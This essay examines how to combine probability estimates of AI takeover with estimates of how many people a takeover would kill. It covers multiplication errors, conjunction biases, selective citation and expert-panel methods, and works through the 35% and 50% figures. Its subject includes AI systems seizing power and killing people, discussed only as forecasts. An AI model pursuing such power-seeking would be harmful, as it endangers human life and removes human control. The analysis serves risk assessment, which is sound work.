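In a made-up example, Ana and Ben agree that alignment is either hard or easy. If it's hard, AIs take over with 60% probability and kill 80% of people when they do. If it's easy, the figures are 10% and 20%. Ana thinks the two cases are equally likely, while Ben gives the hard case a 10% chance.

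| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is hard | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of takeover | 35% | 15% |
| Chance that alignment is hard, given takeover | 86% | 40% |
| Expected share of deaths, given takeover | 71% | 44% |
| Product | 25% | 6.6% |

Ben correctly raises his chance that alignment is hard from 10% to 40% when he supposes a takeover, which makes his expected share of deaths 44%. But a reader who multiplies Ana's 35% by Ben's 44% gets 15.4%, well below Ana's own 25%. If Ben had forgotten to update and kept the hard case at 10%, his expected share of deaths would be 26% and the product only 9.1%. That product would reflect both his mistake and the difference between his starting beliefs and Ana's.

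Multiplying Ben's 15% for the earlier stage by Ana's 71% for the later one gives 10.7%, which is too high for Ben. Borrowing can therefore raise the result as well as lower it. It lowers the result when the person who supplies the later estimate thinks the earlier stage is less likely, for reasons that also make them expect less harm. This is common if readers take a high takeover forecast from a worried researcher and then look for a moderate second opinion on what would follow.

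With more people, the problem can appear at every stage. In the made-up model of Trump's campaign, one person who updates fully gets 13.1%. If six people each estimate one stage, and each treats Trump as an unknown who is as likely to be weak as strong, their answers multiply to Silver's 1.6%. Each answer would be reasonable for a candidate they knew nothing about, but five of the six should be about a candidate who has already got through at least one stage.

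The multiple-stage fallacy wouldn't necessarily make the 17.5% too low. That estimate has only two factors at the top level, and Greenblatt built his 50% largely from stages that people have to get through to survive, such as an AI having a small motive to spare them and then acting on it. If he set the probabilities of these stages too low, or didn't update enough between them, he would have underestimated survival and overestimated deaths, even though the same bias makes a takeover look too unlikely in Carlsmith's chain.

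## Evidence that products can come out too high

Avoiding extreme probabilities makes a product too low only when the stages should get high numbers. Saying 80% for a stage that should get 95% lowers the product by about 16%, while saying 10% for a stage that should get 0.1% makes the product 100 times too high. Thorstad gave 0.1% to Carlsmith's premise that alignment is hard and 0.5% to the one about disempowerment. If Thorstad is right, a more timid reviewer who shares his views but rounds both numbers up to 10% would get a total of 0.04% instead of 0.00002%, which is about 2,000 times too high.

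In a long chain, cautious answers at other stages can offset such an error, but canceling one hundredfold overestimate would take 27 stages marked down from 95% to 80%. In a product of two factors, only one other number could offset it. With Greenblatt's 50% as the second factor, a takeover whose probability should be 0.1% would add 0.05% to expected deaths, but a forecaster who gave it 10% would get 5%, and one who gave it 30% would get 15%.

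People tend to overestimate rare dangers. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated the number of deaths from rare causes and underestimated the number from common ones. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists some of the estimates. The typical estimate was 183 deaths a year for botulism, which killed about 2 Americans a year, and 7,109 for strokes, which killed about 209,000.

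In an experiment in the same paper, participants estimated how deadly various conditions are for those who have them, which is closer to estimating how many people would die after a takeover. One group estimated deaths per 100,000 people affected. Another estimated survivors per death, and the researchers converted the answers to the same scale.

| Condition | Deaths per 100,000, asked directly | Deaths per 100,000, from the survival question | Actual |
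|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 26 | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 535 | 17 | 76 |
| Stroke | 11,011 | 181 | 11,765 |
| Heart attack | 13,011 | 131 | 16,250 |

Asking directly gave good estimates for strokes and heart attacks but much too high an estimate for influenza. Asking about survivors gave an estimate for heart attacks a hundredth as large. If wording matters this much for familiar illnesses, it could also matter for an AI takeover, where nobody can look up the right answer.

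Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, attribute many errors of judgement to random noise. In their model, people follow the laws of probability but sometimes misread the cases they draw on. If they misread a fraction d of cases, the average estimate of a true probability p is

estimate = d + (1 − 2d) × p

If d is 5%, a value chosen for illustration, an estimate that should be 0.1% becomes 5.1%, 50% stays the same, and 95% becomes 90.5%. Six stages with a correct probability of 95% each should multiply to 74%, but the noisy estimates multiply to 55%. If the correct probability for one of the six is 0.1% instead, the product should be 0.08%, but the same noise raises it to 3.1%, about 40 times too high.

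Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that estimates are also pulled towards moderate numbers because people start by giving every listed option an equal probability and then adjust too little. People would start at 50% for a yes-or-no question about extinction, and at 25% for each outcome in a list of four. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias in their studies, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

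High stage probabilities can also be too high. Slovic and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply. Six stages at 99% multiply to 94%, but six at 73% multiply to 15%. Soares gave 95% or 100% to four of Carlsmith's six premises, and his product was 69%. If the right probability for each of those four were 80%, the product would be 31%. A quiz about causes of death is only loosely comparable to an argument about AI, but the result is evidence against assuming that people always err by being too cautious.

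### Adding up the routes

One remedy for a chain that leaves out some routes to disaster is to list them and add their probabilities. If the routes can't happen together, the rule is

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

An EA Forum writer pointed out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to a danger makes the total far too high, and called this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If ten routes each deserve 1%, but a forecaster who is uncomfortable going below 3% gives each of them 3%, the total is 30% instead of 10%. The writer rarely sees people do this sum explicitly. More often, they call the case for a danger "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and leave readers thinking the total must be high. The writer added that such an argument is wrong only if it overestimates the routes.

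Adding the probabilities of several routes gives too high a total when more than one of them can happen, even if each probability is correct. Ten independent routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 65%.

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover is partly a sum of this kind. His 4% chance of extinction from active motives to kill covers both strange preferences about humans and threats. A reader who listed those two motives separately and gave each 4% would raise the sum of Greenblatt's extinction risks from 24% to 28% without learning anything new about AI.

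Experiments suggest that people really do respond to lists this way. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many out of every 100 failures each reason would explain. The full diagram had six named branches and one for all other problems. Two more groups saw versions with three of the named branches missing. Those people should have moved the missing share to "other", but they moved only a small part of it:

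| Who saw the shortened diagram | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share implied by the full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. In another study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. Fischhoff and his colleagues also found the reverse effect, with people considering a branch more important when the diagram split it in two. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laypeople, found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors of this kind but still didn't fully correct for what was missing.

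These results show that estimates depend on the list people see, but not which list gives the most accurate estimate. A list of ten ways for AI to kill everyone, with no ways for people to survive, is like a shortened diagram. Its readers will probably overestimate the danger, while people who see only a list of safeguards will probably underestimate it.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a general account of the effect. In one of its studies, people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. One possible explanation is that people assume a researcher names a cause because it is important. To test this, Tversky and Koehler let each participant's own phone number pick the question. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated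 what share of couples have exactly three children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

In support theory, a description of an event has a certain amount of support, written s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of an event tends to increase its support. Suppose a forecaster gives "most people die" and "most people survive" 50% each because each has a support of 1 (the support values here are made up). If naming three causes of death raises the support for death to 1.5, the judged probability of death rises to 60%. If naming three reasons why people might survive instead raises the support for survival to 1.5, the judged probability of death falls to 40%. Multiplying these by Shlegeris's 35% for takeover gives a 21% or 14% chance of a takeover in which most people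 die. Greenblatt discusses both causes of death and reasons for an AI to spare people, so it isn't obvious which way this would have pushed his estimate.

### Direct estimates of combined events

People's direct estimates of the probability that several things will all happen tend to be too high, so comparing a product with the same person's direct estimate isn't a reliable test for the multiple-stage fallacy.

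Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between bets whose true odds were easy to calculate. One bet paid out on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble going back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only

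0.9<sup>7</sup> = 48%

People seemed to base their estimates for the whole series on the 90% chance for each draw. Anyone who estimated the series directly at, say, 70% would get a much lower answer by multiplying, and the lower answer would be correct.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found a similar error in forecasts. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The typical answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Students made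 the same error when they gave 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

A plausible cause makes an outcome easier to believe, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that using detailed scenarios to estimate probabilities can be very misleading. They also suggest that people more naturally judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. The conditional probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the joint probability. This could explain why two of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave their probability for the disempowerment stage as their total.

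Tversky and Kahneman reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people's estimates of the probability of A and B together are generally higher than the product P(A) × P(B|A). So when Kokotajlo's stages multiply to 44% but he gives 65% overall, there are at least two possible explanations. His stage estimates may be too low, as Yudkowsky would expect, or his direct estimate may be too high, as in Bar-Hillel's bets. We can't tell which is right from the gap alone.

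Breaking a question into parts does seem to help with the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the 147 who answered this version, 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first, which is impossible. The share who made the mistake fell when the researchers changed the questions:

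| Version of the questions | Share making the mistake |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Avoiding this mistake is easier than getting the joint probability right. If half the men were over 55 and 20% of those had had a heart attack, the correct answer would be 10%. Someone who said 15% would still be too high, even if they had put heart attacks among all the men at 18%. (These percentages are made up.)

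*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that experience with the separate events made people's joint estimates follow the true probabilities more closely, but the estimates were still too high. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) reports that people use different strategies to judge combined events, so no single correction is likely to work for everyone.

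This evidence may not apply to AI, for two reasons. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and say that the results don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. Costello and Watts note that the conjunction fallacy occurs in 80% or more of judgements about some events but is very rare for others.

People also make the opposite mistake, underestimating the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Bar-Hillel offered a bet that paid out if at least one of seven draws from a bag that was 10% red came up red. The chance of winning was 52%, but most people preferred a 50% bet on a single draw. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts. Any particular route to a takeover needs several things to happen, which could make a direct estimate too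 high, but there may be many developers and many routes, which could make it too low.

### Who publishes a forecast

The people who publish takeover forecasts are often those most worried about a takeover. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%. The organisers acknowledged that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved dedicated attention. A commenter added that people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to become safety leaders. The commenter also said that people who care mainly about present harms from AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

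Another critic thought the organisers had chosen whom to invite partly by whether they agreed with a particular cluster of organisations, which he guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also complained that participants had received influential memos from members of that cluster before the survey. An organiser accepted that the event selected for a focus on existential risk but thought the critic overstated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The critic's example was a set of memos about humans using AI to seize power, which may have affected answers about where to spend money more than they affected the 25% figure.

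Inviting more of the missing groups might not have lowered the estimate. A third commenter listed several groups the critic might have meant, including academic machine learning researchers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the movement to pause AI. Many people in the last two are more pessimistic than the survey's median respondent.

A simple example shows how strong selection could be. Suppose 80 out of 100 researchers put takeover at 2% and the other 20 put it at 40%, for an average of 9.6%. If half of the worried researchers publish a forecast but only one in twenty of the others do, readers will see ten forecasts of 40% and four of 2%. Those average 29%, three times the true average, although everyone has reported their beliefs honestly. (All these numbers are made up.)

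Some people work on AI safety because they studied the arguments and found them convincing, so ignoring their estimates would discard what they learned. But readers can't tell from a list of published forecasts how many equally well-informed people studied the same arguments, weren't persuaded and went to work on something else.

Sceptical panels are also selected. Superforecasters qualify through their record on short-term questions, where expecting little change is often a good strategy, but that strategy may work less well for a technology with no precedent. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk included its sceptics because they were sceptical, so neither their very low median nor the concerned group's high one is a neutral estimate.

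### Choosing the highest figure for each factor

The person doing the multiplying can add a further bias. A writer who wants a frightening number can search for the highest takeover forecast and the highest death toll, and cite a real source for each. Taking the highest answer for every premise from Carlsmith and his nine reviewers gives

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.54, or 54%

The highest total from any one of the ten people is Kokotajlo's 43.5%. A writer who wanted to dismiss the risk could multiply the lowest answers instead, which gives about 0.000001%, well below even Thorstad's total.

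Picking the highest figures can distort the result even if all the forecasters basically agree. Carlsmith and Christiano both said that their own estimates change from day to day. Imagine five people who all believe on reflection that takeover has a 30% chance, but who are equally likely to write down 20%, 30% or 40% on a given day. The chance that at least one of them writes 40% is

1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup> = 87%

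Five other people think half of humanity would die, and each is equally likely to write 40%, 50% or 60%. A writer who takes the highest figure from each group will multiply 40% by 60% about three quarters of the time. The product is 24%, but everyone's considered view implies 15%.

A reader can't detect this kind of selection from the two cited sources alone, so it helps to know how the writer found them and whether the writer chose them before knowing the product. The 17.5% is less open to this objection than most mixed products, because Shlegeris himself linked to the notes that contain the 50%.

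A product that is too high for deaths through takeover can still be closer to the total risk of death from AI, because it leaves out every other route. Suppose takeover deserves 24% rather than 35%, and that AI would kill 4% of people if there were no takeover. With Greenblatt's 50%, expected deaths through takeover are 12%, and the other deaths add 0.76 × 4%, or 3%. The 17.5% would then overstate deaths from takeover by 5.5 percentage points, but all deaths from AI by only 2.5. (The 24% and the 4% are illustrative.)

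## How to combine estimates from different people soundly

After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, European governments responded to the fallout in different and often conflicting ways, and several institutes began building a shared system for predicting the effects of a nuclear accident. Some scientists modelled how much radioactive material would escape, others how it would spread through the air, and others what it would do to people, animals and plants. Each model passed only averages to the next, which discarded the uncertainty. Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, call this method naive and potentially very misleading. They worked out when someone can adopt the estimates of several separate expert panels and still have consistent beliefs.

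Their simplest example has the same form as a takeover forecast multiplied by a fatality estimate. One panel estimates the chance that some food has become poisonous. Another panel, made up of experts on quality control, estimates how likely the controls are to be good enough, first supposing that the food is poisonous and then supposing that it isn't. Someone who belongs to neither panel can combine these numbers if four conditions hold:

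- Everyone agrees on what the events are and on which of them can affect which.
- Each panel defers to the others outside its own subject.
- The panels' uncertainties are independent, so that, given what everybody already knows, finding out that one panel's number should be higher wouldn't change another panel's number.
- The panels supply enough numbers to calculate the answer.

Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018), in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference*, show how badly the calculation can go wrong. In an invented sample of 100 foodstuffs, 50 are poisonous and the controls fail for 50, but only 5 are both poisonous and missed by the controls. If each panel sees only its own total, each reports 50%, and the product is 25%. Anyone who sees all the data would say about 5%. The second panel could have prevented the error by reporting how often the controls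 fail for poisonous food, which is 5 times out of 50:

0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5%

Independent panels can lose their independence if a study like this one informs both panels' estimates. Smith and colleagues also warn that unless someone plans beforehand how the parts will fit together, there may be no valid way to combine them afterwards.

### Nine panels on food security

*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca et al., 2020) applies the theory to a model meant to help local councils choose between policies. The model has 16 variables, divided among nine panels. The weather panel's forecasts go to the panel on food supply, whose forecasts go to the panel on food prices. A panel on the economy informs the panels on oil prices, living costs and household income. Food prices and household income then determine the outcomes councils care about, such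 as hospital admissions for malnutrition.

Some causes affect more than one panel's subject. Flooding, for example, can destroy crops and block the roads that food travels on. If the panels on production and distribution each made their own assumptions about floods, their forecasts might be incompatible. Barons and colleagues recommend giving flood risk its own panel and having the other panels use its forecast.

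The model is a proof of concept. Its creators stood in for the panels by fitting plausible models to public data from 2008 to 2018, and left out social unrest because they had no data on it. They showed that the calculations can be done, but did not show that nine real panels would agree on the structure or forecast well.

### Takeover and deaths as two panels

Shlegeris's 35% and Greenblatt's 50% only partly meet the first condition. Shlegeris probably had a similar event in mind, but he didn't define it, and his ten-year limit doesn't apply to the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate.

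Shlegeris mostly defers to Greenblatt on what happens after a takeover, but nothing in the exchange shows Greenblatt accepting Shlegeris's 35%. Smith and colleagues also expect each panel to be able to explain its numbers to an outside auditor. Greenblatt's notes partly explain his, but Shlegeris gave his 35% in a short forum comment without an argument for it.

The two estimates most clearly fail the condition of independence. Suppose new research showed that ordinary training leaves AIs with no concern for people at all. Shlegeris would presumably raise his 35%, and Greenblatt would have to raise his 50%, because it depends on an 85% chance that the AIs have some small motive to spare people. The estimates are dependent because the same unknown facts about AI affect both. The two men are also colleagues who share evidence, but the theory allows for common knowledge. Greenblatt's estimate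 assumes a takeover, which accounts for some of the dependence, but it relies on his own view of which takeovers are likely.

The two numbers are enough to calculate the expected share of people who eventually die through a takeover that happens within ten years. Calculating all deaths from AI would also require a figure for deaths without a takeover, just as the food example needs a second number for food that isn't poisonous. The two numbers also aren't enough to calculate deaths within the ten years.

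The AI equivalent of flood risk might be how far ahead of humans the AIs are. A third forecaster could estimate how likely each size of lead is, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt could each give a separate estimate for each size. That would remove one of the main causes their estimates share, though probably not all of them.

### How recent AI risk models do it

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, faced the same problem with longer chains. Their project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model, the expected yearly damage is

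number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself split into steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They first worked alone, then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and revised them.

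Each expert in the project estimated every factor, apart from a few steps that attackers nearly always complete even without AI. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's answers, calculated the damage and repeated the process many times. Each simulated total therefore reflects one person's view. The simulation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* instead took each stage's estimate from a different respondent, which cut its average by nearly half.

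The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), explains that the same people estimated everything because having estimated a model's other factors helps experts with many of the estimates. It also describes a drawback of splitting a model into narrow steps. Experts may each picture a different mechanism when making their estimates, so the combined result may not match any coherent scenario. A reader who asks Maria about the train and Tom about the bus has a similar problem.

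The questions also specify the AI's ability. Experts estimated each factor for an AI that could solve a particular task from a standard test but nothing harder, then again for more capable AIs. This kept them from imagining a weak AI for one step and a powerful one for the next. Forecasters estimating takeover and fatality risk could likewise all answer for an AI with the same stated abilities.

Some dependence remains within each expert's answers. The methodology paper acknowledges that the models don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Suppose an expert thinks there will be either 100 attackers who each succeed 10% of the time or 300 who each succeed 30% of the time, and that the two cases are equally likely. With one attack each, that means 10 or 90 successes, an average of 50. Multiplying the averages,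 200 attackers and a 20% chance, gives only 40. (These numbers are made up.)

A good method of combining estimates can't make up for experts who don't know the answer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions. Their experts' estimates of the extra damage from AI were so skewed that the average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

It can also be hard to find people who can estimate every factor. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates need experts who understand both AI and the danger in question, and that such people are rare. For biological attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls for panels that include experts in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence. SaferAI's procedure suggests letting the specialists explain their stages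 to each other and then having everyone estimate the whole chain, instead of giving each specialist one stage to estimate.

### Getting a product that somebody believes

The most reliable way to avoid a mixed product is to ask one person for every factor and for the joint figure as well. Shlegeris, for example, could answer three questions:

- How likely is an AI takeover in the next ten years?
- If one happens, what share of people will it have killed by the end of the ten years?
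- What share of people do you expect an AI takeover to kill in the next ten years?

If he answered 35%, 40% and 10%, the first two would multiply to 14%, and he could decide which of the three to change. (The 40% and the 10% are made up.) Asking the third question on another day may help, because otherwise the forecaster may just multiply the first two answers, as most of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument probably did. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models as simulated experts, describes a similar choice. Keeping a simulated expert's earlier answers in view makes related estimates more consistent, while erasing them makes each estimate more independent.

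If several people are willing to answer, an analyst should multiply each person's factors together before averaging across people, because averaging first discards the covariance between the factors. This is possible only if survey organisers publish each respondent's answers together. Many publish just the median for each question, which isn't enough.

Forecasters who won't estimate the second factor may still be willing to say whether they accept somebody else's number. Shlegeris did roughly this when he said he "mostly" agreed with Greenblatt. It would be useful to ask him whether his own figure for deaths is higher or lower than 50%, and by how much. People sometimes approve a number without thinking about it. To test for this, SaferAI sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three of them along with the reasons given. He objected to all three.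 But he was only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data, and someone reviewing estimates of deaths after a takeover might well accept 30% or 70% as readily as 50%. Asking forecasters for their own number before showing them anyone else's is simpler and doesn't require deceiving them.

Sometimes each forecaster will discuss only their own factor. They can then still agree on a short list of kinds of takeover. The first forecaster divides the 35% among them, and the second estimates the deaths in each. With made-up answers:

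| Kind of takeover | First forecaster's chance | Second forecaster's share of deaths | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 15% | 70% | 10.5% |
| Overwhelming | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Slow and patient | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Total | 35% | | 15.5% |

The weights now come from the person who supplied the 35%, which removes the error that arises when forecasters imagine different mixes of takeovers. The forecasters could still disagree about how deadly each kind is, but that is easier to notice and discuss than a disagreement hidden inside an average.

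### A range for the 17.5%

A reader who can't ask anyone anything should give a range. Greenblatt offers one indirectly in his notes for Redwood Research, where he treats the difference between 25% and 90% expected deaths as a moderate disagreement. Multiplying both ends by Shlegeris's 35% gives

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or 8.75%

0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315, or 31.5%

With 8 billion people alive, that is 700 million to 2.5 billion expected deaths. The lower end equals the earlier product for extinction only by coincidence, since the two are different quantities. Greenblatt's corresponding range for extinction is 10% to 90%, which gives 3.5% to 31.5%.

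These ranges aren't corrected for the period. If the average delay between takeover and death were three years, as in an earlier illustration, the expected share of people killed within the ten years would be about 6% to 22%. The ranges also aren't confidence intervals, because Greenblatt didn't say how likely the true figure is to fall inside them.

They also leave out any doubt about the 35%. If takeover could be anywhere from 20% to 50% (an illustrative range), the product would run from 5% to 45%. Those ends may be too extreme, because the low end pairs the lowest values of both factors and the high end pairs the highest. Someone who expects impatient AIs, for example, might combine a low chance of takeover with a high death toll. It's better to describe the ends as results of the multiplication than as the lowest and highest views anyone holds.

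### Separating evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks that a single probability often hides how little a forecaster knows. In his example, you are about to roll a die but have seen only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes the evidence with two established terms, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star, which is 1/6 because you have seen a star on one of the six sides. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star, which is 4/6 because you know that two sides are blank.

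For AI, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against one, and ignorance, which add up to 100%. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics started with an estimate of 0.1% and the concerned group with 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe (0.05%) if the sceptics also saw a lot of evidence against one (49.95%) and the concerned group saw hardly any (0.15%). The groups would then disagree about how strong the reasons for safety are.

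He also works through a case in which two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The combined result depends on what they mean by the other 85% and 80%:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

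If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, neither expert has given any reason to doubt a catastrophe, and the Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If these remainders are evidence against a catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, agree on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, and conflict over the other 29%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the rest, so the 3% becomes 3/71, or 4.2%. If both experts drew their opinions from the same articles, neither rule is suitable, and Lohn recommends a form of pooling that gives a result between their two numbers.

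The example is a good reason to ask forecasters what evidence they have on each side. But replacing probabilities with this method would make forecasts much less useful. Suppose a ticket costs 10 cents and pays a dollar if there is a catastrophe. Someone who has only a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% can't work out whether to buy it. Lohn's formula for turning his figures back into a probability divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides. An expert with weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would therefore get a probability of 100%, which few people would accept.

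Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and very different results and that no rule is always best. Experts have also had less practice estimating Belief than probability. He says the main aim is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to measure it more accurately. His examples all combine opinions about the same event, so they don't show how to multiply a takeover forecast by a fatality estimate.

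### When the difference matters

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical views, moving from one end of his range for deaths to the other probably shouldn't change what people do. Humans would lose control of their future either way, and that future would probably be much worse. This seems right for someone deciding whether to work on preventing takeovers because of their effect on the long-term future.

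The death toll matters more to someone who is comparing risks by the number of lives at stake. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of AI takeover from 35% to 34.65%, and another would prevent 10 million expected deaths from pandemics for the same money. With 8 billion people alive, the takeover programme would prevent 7 million expected deaths if takeovers kill 25% of people, 14 million if they kill 50%, and about 25 million if they kill 90%. The pandemic programme would be the better choice only in the 25% case. Multiplying estimates from different people could easily produce an error large enough to change the ranking.

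Greenblatt mentions that some measures could reduce deaths from AIs' failed attempts to gain power, even if they didn't stop a takeover in the long run. Better defences against pandemics might be an example. Their value depends almost entirely on how people would die, which a forecast of takeover alone doesn't cover.

Bets are a less clear case. Grilo asked Shlegeris and Greenblatt whether they could agree on a bet about how soon transformative AI will arrive. A dollar to be paid in ten years is worth less to people who may not live to spend it. Ignoring interest and other causes of death, and using the uncorrected range, a person with average exposure should value it at about 91 cents if the chance of dying is 8.75% and about 69 cents if it is 31.5%. But if money would also be useless to the survivors of a takeover, the dollar is worth 65 cents whatever the death toll, because only Shlegeris's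 35% chance of takeover matters.

Anyone who quotes a mixed product should give readers enough information to judge it. For the 17.5%, that would be:

- Sources: Shlegeris gave the 35% in a 2026 forum comment, and Greenblatt gave the 50% in his notes. Greenblatt's later comments imply about 57%.
- Definitions: Greenblatt excludes power that AIs gain through honest trade, and counts some people as dead whose brains an AI has rewired. Shlegeris didn't define takeover.
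- Period: the takeover happens within ten years, but the deaths can come later.
- Quantity: the product is the expected share of people who die through a takeover. It isn't the chance of extinction, and it leaves out other deaths from AI.
- Agreement: Shlegeris mostly agrees with Greenblatt's notes, but neither of them has endorsed the product.
- Range: moderate disagreement about deaths alone gives 8.75% to 31.5%.
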